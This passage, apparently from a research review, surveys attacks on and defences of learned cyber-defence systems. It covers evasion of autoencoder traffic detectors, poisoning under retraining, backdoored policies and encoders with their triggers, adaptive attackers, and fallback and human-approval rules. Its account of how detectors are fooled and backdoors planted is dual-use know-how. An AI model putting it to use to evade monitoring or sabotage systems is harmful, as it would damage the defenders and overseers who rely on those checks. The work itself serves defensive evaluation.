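In 2023, Mohus and Li reviewed attacks on models trained without labels and the defences against them. They tested several sets of search terms by checking how many of 13 papers they already knew each set found. One set found 11 but returned 121,004 records, too many to read. The set they chose found six, so they also followed the references and citations of the papers they kept, for two rounds. This gave 9,129 records in total. They screened titles and abstracts, scored the remaining papers on 11 quality questions and kept 114, of which 24 came from the original search. Removing duplicates and older versions left 86.

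The review concluded that unsupervised models lack effective, general defences apart from differential privacy. Differential privacy is little help to the imagined company, because it protects the training records, and an intruder can evade an autoencoder without knowing what those were. Against evasion, the review lists adversarial training and smoothing. Adversarial training can make an autoencoder worse on clean data and may not help against kinds of perturbation that weren't used in the training. Smoothing hides the model's gradients, and it helped noticeably only against attackers who knew the model.

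The review also has gaps. It excluded papers from before 2011, including Kloft and Laskov's proof about drift. Its search terms included autoencoders, clustering and generative adversarial networks but not contrastive or self-supervised learning, so it is a weak guide to pretrained encoders. Mohus and Li ran their last search in August 2022.

Later work changes part of the verdict, because some traffic detectors now have proven protection against evasion. In *BARS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed certifying traffic detectors by adding random noise, as policy smoothing does for agents. Wang, who presented the paper, listed Kitsune among the systems it concerns. *CertTA*, by Yan, Liu and colleagues, considers an intruder who pads or delays real packets or inserts dummy ones. Its published code contains three unsupervised anomaly detectors, including Kitsune. The verdict on poisoning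 largely stands, because the newer proofs cover only simple models. At least six other defences are missing or incomplete.

### Guarantees counted in hosts

A useful guarantee for the company's agent would set a lower bound on its expected return when an intruder falsifies every reading from up to k hosts. Counting hosts is better than counting single readings, because an intruder who controls a host can falsify its readings for as long as they control it.

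Current certificates for policies, including those for CAMP, instead limit the length of the changes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that the usual Gaussian noise can certify only a ball around the input, in which every direction counts equally. Researchers have found noise that stretches the ball in some directions, but the company needs a different shape that allows any change to a few hosts' readings and no change to the rest.

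Extra sensors could help. Suppose three independent sensors watch each server, each misses 10% of compromises, and the agent follows the majority. Without tampering, the majority misses 2.8% of compromises. If the intruder silences one sensor, the other two must both detect the compromise, and the majority misses 19%. The guarantee would therefore have to be probabilistic, and it would fail if the sensors weren't independent. Three monitoring programs on one server count as a single sensor, because an intruder who controls the server controls all three.

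The number of falsified hosts can also grow during an attack, since an intruder who hides one compromised host can use it to reach the next. A proof that covers k falsified hosts must therefore also show that the agent stops the intruder from compromising another.

Researchers could test such a guarantee on MiniCAGE, the small simulator with 13 hosts. For each of the 377 ways to choose one, two or three hosts, an attacker would train against the finished policy while falsifying every reading from the chosen hosts. The defence would succeed if no attacker pushed the return below the proven level and that level was higher than a fixed playbook's return under the same attacks.

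### Attackers withheld from training

Nobody is likely to prove that a defender on a realistic network can withstand every strategy an intruder might use. The evidence has to be statistical, and it must come from tests against attackers that are new to the defender. McFadden and colleagues recommend testing defenders against unseen strategies. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) make similar recommendations in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, after a workshop with 25 specialists from universities, industry and government. They want simulators to support attackers that behave randomly, switch strategies and adapt, and they suggest training attackers and defenders together where possible.

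A defender should be tested against attackers that adapt to it as well as against unseen scripts, because a real intruder can adapt. Once the defender's weights are frozen, a separate team should train new attackers against it and report the damage after, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 practice episodes. Unlike a single score, these results would show how much practice an intruder needs. A defender that fails only after 10,000 episodes may be safe enough if nobody can copy it or simulate its network.

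Such tests need many episodes. In the CAGE 4 audit, an average over 100 episodes against Wrecker had a standard error of about 32 points. With that much noise, researchers would need about 900 episodes per defender for a 30-point gap between two defenders to equal two standard errors. They would also need to train each defender several times, because one run may be lucky. McFadden and colleagues found that two-thirds of the 66 papers they reviewed neglected this kind of variation.

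The test should also account for how hard each attacker is to stop, by comparing the defender with one that has perfect information. The defender would pass if the performance gap between the two were about as small against the withheld attackers as against those it trained on.

### Checking a policy without a clean copy

Among existing checks, BehaviorGuard needs records of clean behaviour, and Plan2Cleanse can miss rare triggers. Mohus and Li describe a similar problem with generative models, where inspecting their parameters or behaviour worked only if the defender already knew something about the attacker.

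A checker could rule out short triggers by trying them all. Suppose the trigger is a series of scans of different hosts in a fixed order. With 13 hosts there are 1,716 possible series of three scans, and a simulator could run each of them many times. The company would then know whether any such series makes the agent ignore an intruder, at least from the starting points tested. This method becomes impractical for longer triggers, because there are about 52 million possible series of eight scans. A checker for those would have to use the policy's weights to narrow the search.

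A convincing trial would be blind, with one team preparing 50 clean policies and 50 with backdoors, and another trying to tell them apart. The triggers should be ones that an intruder could produce on the simulated network. Some backdoors should be inserted by editing the policy's weights, since InfrectroRL used this method to defeat two defences that reconstruct the trigger. Some of the clean policies should have serious ordinary weaknesses, to test whether the checker wrongly flags badly trained policies as sabotaged. Even if the checker flagged none of the 50 clean policies, its true false positive rate could be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence.

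### Evasion tests with packets that still work

Suppose a company adds a detector of adversarial traffic that flags 900 of 1,000 altered attacks. The alterations broke 400 of the attacks, and the company's autoencoder already catches another 500 that still work. If the 100 attacks the detector misses are the ones that still work and evade the autoencoder, the detector adds no protection despite its 90% detection rate.

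A detector should therefore be judged only on attacks that cross a network, achieve their purpose and evade the original model. The two detectors that Bunzel and Siwakoti published in July 2026 have not met this standard. To apply it, researchers would send the altered packets from one machine to another, record them on arrival and recompute the features from the recording. They would also check that each attack still worked, for example that a port scan found the open ports.

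The attacker in this test must know the new detector and be able to adapt to it. The attacker would have a copy of both models, search for packets that pass both, send them, observe what changed in transit and try again. The researchers would then report the share of working attacks that escape detection and the number of false alarms per day on several weeks of ordinary traffic from another network.

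Certificates like those of Yan and colleagues could make part of this search unnecessary. If a proof covers every delay of up to half a second, an attacker gains nothing by trying shorter ones. The attacker could still wait two seconds, split the attack into several connections or write entirely new traffic instead of slightly altering existing traffic. Certification by added noise also tends to reduce accuracy, so false alarms must be counted here too.

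### Retraining with a proven limit on drift

A safe retraining rule would limit how far an intruder can move the detector, whatever traffic they send. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) provides a method for proving such limits. It assumes an attacker who observes the model as it learns and chooses each poisoned record accordingly. Each new record is poisoned with probability ε, and the attacker can choose poisoned records only from a fixed set.

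Write θ for the model's current parameters, θ′ for the parameters after one update, z for the poisoned record, and ℓ(θ) for what the attacker gains when the parameters are θ. For any function λ of the parameters, the attacker's average gain in the long run is at most

max over θ and z: E[λ(θ′)] + ℓ(θ) − λ(θ)

This works because each update's λ(θ′) becomes the next update's λ(θ), so over many updates these terms cancel and only the average gain remains. The defender has to find a λ that makes the limit as low as possible.

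Take a detector that keeps a centre θ and updates it by the rule θ′ = θ + η(z − θ) − ησθ. The last term is a penalty that pulls the centre towards zero. Suppose clean records average zero, poisoned ones can be at most A, and the attacker wants θ to be large, so ℓ(θ) = θ. With λ(θ) = θ/(η(1 + σ)), everything that depends on θ cancels and the limit is

εA / (1 + σ)

If 5% of records are poison and A is 10, the centre can average at most 0.5 without the penalty and 0.25 with σ = 1. But the penalty also halves the detector's response to real changes, so if normal traffic moved to an average of 2, the centre would settle near 1.

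Bose and colleagues worked out limits for estimating a mean and for linear classifiers, using either a penalty or added noise as the defence, and left other models to future work. The general formula also applies to an autoencoder, but using it requires finding the maximum over every possible setting of the autoencoder's weights, which is far harder than for a single centre.

The proof also depends on the attacker poisoning only a limited share of the data. If an intruder controls the only sensor on a water tank, ε can be 1. Without the penalty, the limit is then A, the largest value the attacker could send anyway. A retraining rule for such a plant would need a second source of data that the intruder doesn't control.

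The two recordings of the water-treatment testbed, made before and after its behaviour changed, would make a good test of a retraining rule. The rule should adapt to the newer recording with few false alarms, and an attacker who knows the weights and the retraining schedule should fail to hide any of the recorded attacks. Both measurements are essential because a detector that never retrained would resist the poisoning perfectly but could not adapt.

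### An encoder's origin and behaviour

A digital signature can show that a downloaded encoder is the file its builder released. This would stop an attacker from passing off a copy backdoored with BadEncoder as the builder's own, but it would not protect against PoisonedEncoder, because an honest builder would unknowingly sign an encoder trained on poisoned data.

To defend against poisoned training data, the builder would have to publish a signed record of the data, code and settings so that someone else could repeat the training. Repeated training rarely gives identical weights, because parallel processors add numbers in varying order, so the checker would need to know how much two untampered copies normally differ. Many builders also can't publish their data, since recorded traffic contains private information. An independent auditor could instead repeat the training on the builder's premises,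 but someone would have to pay for another full training run.

The company also needs to check how the model behaves, because a builder may be dishonest or may miss the poison. It should test whether any short pattern of bytes under an intruder's control gives unrelated connections nearly the same vector. Existing searches for such patterns were designed for images, where a trigger can go almost anywhere. On a network, the search should cover only bytes that an intruder can set and that survive the company's preprocessing.

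Researchers have not settled which training methods give the most robust encoders, even for images. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) lists this as an open question and compares seven encoders with a supervised model on ImageNet and nine other image datasets. A similar comparison for traffic would need several clean and backdoored encoders, test data without the leaks that inflated earlier scores, and at least two tools built on each encoder. Testers would check the encoders before and after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning might remove a backdoor or activate one.

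### When the detector feeds the agent

The company's agent acts on the autoencoder's alarms, so an intruder who evades the autoencoder also gives the agent a false observation. The agent's observation of a host at step t is

oₜ = 1 if e(xₜ + δₜ) > τ, and 0 otherwise

where xₜ is the intruder's traffic, δₜ is the disguise and e is the reconstruction error. The intruder wants disguises that minimise the agent's return over the whole episode. Evading every alarm is unnecessary. The intruder only has to avoid alarms at the steps where a response would stop the attack, and may even want one elsewhere if it makes the agent isolate a healthy server.

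Suppose the agent restores the file server after any alarm, and an intruder needs three steps there to reach the company's database. If the detector catches ordinary malicious traffic 90% of the time at each step, the intruder gets through with probability 0.1³, or one time in 1,000. A disguise that lowers detection to 30% raises this to 0.7³, or about one time in three. An experiment on the detector alone would show only a partial success for the attacker, since some of the disguised traffic is still caught, but the intruder would reach the database about 340 times as often.

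The disguise also makes the agent's training misleading. Suppose half the servers are compromised during a serious incident, and the detector never raises false alarms. If the detector misses 10% of compromises, a server without an alarm has a 9% chance of being compromised. That is below the 29% at which restoring becomes worthwhile in the earlier example, so the agent should wait. If a disguise raises the miss rate to 70%, the chance rises to 41%, and the agent should restore servers that show no alarm. But it learned to wait in that situation, because the detector worked well during training.

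The experiments on evasion measured the detector's verdicts, and most experiments on false observations gave the attacker direct control over what the agent sees. FARLAND, the simulator that Molina-Markham and colleagues built, comes closest to combining the two kinds of attack. According to Hicks and colleagues, it includes attackers that manipulate the defender's observations. But in the experiment with deceptive intruders, the agent received counts of events, not alarms from an autoencoder.

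Researchers could test this directly by training an agent on a working detector's alarms and comparing four conditions: ordinary traffic, disguised traffic handled by a fixed response rule, disguised traffic handled by the agent, and traffic that the attacker optimises against both the detector and the agent. The difference between the last two would show how much an intruder gains from knowing the agent. The Cyberwheel simulator would suit this test because it builds the agent's observations from existing detection tools.

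One possible defence is to vary the detector's miss rate during training, so that the agent learns to give less weight to the absence of an alert when other evidence suggests an intrusion. That would probably cause more unnecessary restores when the detector is right.

### Better simulators and better scores

Most of these tests need simulators that resemble real networks more closely. Hicks and colleagues distinguish how well the simulated hosts, users and attackers match real ones from how the designer turns network events into observations, actions, rewards and time steps. A faithful copy of a network can still produce a poor agent if, for example, the agent's observations include facts that no monitoring tool could supply, such as a list of compromised hosts. The specialists called these "magic" observations.

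They also recommend replacing turn-based simulators, where possible, with ones in which actions take different amounts of time and can overlap. In a real network, restoring a host might take minutes while the intruder continues to act. They want designers of simple simulators to check the results against real software. These recommendations are the considered opinion of people who build such systems, and the workshop did not test them. They warn that features the agent doesn't need may give attackers more to manipulate.

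Better scores would help even with existing simulators. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, point out that an intruder can take a host in the middle of a step and lose it before the end, when the simulator calculates the reward. Their score for each step is

max(hosts compromised during the step, hosts compromised at the end)

If an intruder holds three hosts and the agent restores one before the step ends, the score is 3, not 2. They also report the average over the worst 5% of episodes, which a company would want to know before choosing an agent. Suppose one agent averages two compromised hosts in every episode, while another averages one in 95 of 100 episodes and 21 in the other five. Both average two overall, but over the worst 5% the first averages two and the second 21.

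Bates and colleagues used their score to compare reward functions, with 25 training runs for each setting and 1,000 test episodes for each policy. In one simulator, a simple reward worked best on average. It gave the agent one point when no host was compromised and took one away when every host was compromised. The usual detailed rewards, with separate penalties for actions and compromised hosts, produced worse defenders and less reliable training. The attackers followed fixed strategies, so these results don't show whether simple rewards also help against an attacker that adapts.

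Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, propose a score that reflects what a company values. It adds up the attacker's successful disruptions of critical services over a period:

ΔR = Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ (disruptions of service j) × cost(i, j)

Here i is a goal, such as keeping data secret or keeping services available, and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose secrecy has a weight of 0.6 and availability 0.4, and each attack on the database reduces secrecy by 10 points and availability by 5. Two attacks then cause a loss of 2 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5) = 16. To compare networks, Cadet and colleagues divide this by the largest loss possible in the period. If the largest loss comes from ten attacks on the database, it is 80, and the result is 16 / 80 = 0.2.

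Neither score fully measures the attack in which forged alerts make an agent cut off its own database. Cadet and colleagues count only disruptions by the attacker, and Bates and colleagues count compromised hosts. An agent that isolated every server could score well on both even if nobody in the company could work. A complete evaluation would also measure how long employees lost each service, whoever caused the loss.

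### Training on a running network

Training on real software also avoids a simulator's errors. In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) trained a defender on an eight-host network of virtual machines with real vulnerabilities and automated users. The agent observes the network every five seconds, so an episode of 100 steps takes about eight minutes. Three days of training allow only about 520 episodes if they run one at a time, whereas one of the CAGE 4 defenders trained for 500,000.

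To learn from limited experience, the agent builds a model of how the network responds and practises mostly inside that model. It separates the effects of its own actions from those of users, and estimates what kind of attacker it faces. Du and Kiekintveld report that the agent's loss was about half that of two standard methods given the same computing resources. They describe the network as operational, but it had no real employees or intruders.

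They also exclude the attacks relevant here, in which the attacker adapts to the defender, poisons its training or crafts adversarial inputs. Training on a live network might make some of these attacks easier. An intruder already on the network would supply some of the experience the agent learns from, much as in Han and colleagues' experiments, and could teach it a false model of the network. A sensible next experiment would repeat the three days of training with an intruder present who behaves like an ordinary user until training ends.

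### Fallback rules and human approval

Until such defences exist, a company can limit what a learned agent may do. For example, a fallback rule can replace the policy with a fixed playbook when something looks wrong, such as two sensors disagreeing about a server or the agent isolating ten hosts in a minute. This limits the damage from a misled policy even if the company does not know which attack misled it.

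False alarms are the main drawback of the fallback rule. An agent that acts every five seconds makes 17,280 decisions a day. If the rule wrongly intervenes in 1% of them, the playbook takes over about 173 times a day, and the company has little reason to run the agent. At 0.01%, the playbook takes over about twice a day. An intruder who knows the playbook could also trigger the fallback deliberately, so the playbook has to be safe under attack as well.

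Human approval takes time, and Du and Kiekintveld write that intruders can move from first reconnaissance to stealing data within minutes. If an analyst takes five minutes to approve an action, the agent in their network waits for 60 of an episode's 100 steps. The number of actions to review is also a problem. KEEP issues about 77 restore commands per CAGE 4 episode, which would take an analyst more than an hour to review at one minute each.

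Approval therefore makes more sense for some actions than for others. Let q be the share of proposed isolations that are mistaken, W the loss from one mistaken isolation, and D the loss from delaying a correct one. If the analyst always decides correctly, approval is worthwhile when

qW > (1 − q)D, or q > D / (W + D)

Suppose that waiting for an analyst's approval loses 20 points when the agent's proposal is correct, while wrongly isolating the database loses 60 and wrongly isolating a laptop loses 2. Requiring approval is then worthwhile if more than 25% of proposals to isolate the database are mistaken, but for laptops the threshold is about 91%. With these invented values, the company might let the agent isolate laptops by itself but require an analyst's approval to isolate the database.

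An intruder can change q by forging alerts, so a rate measured on quiet days may be far too low during an attack. The alerts that deceive the agent may also deceive the analyst. Approval adds protection only if the analyst checks something the intruder hasn't falsified, such as a sensor on another machine, and that check lengthens the delay.
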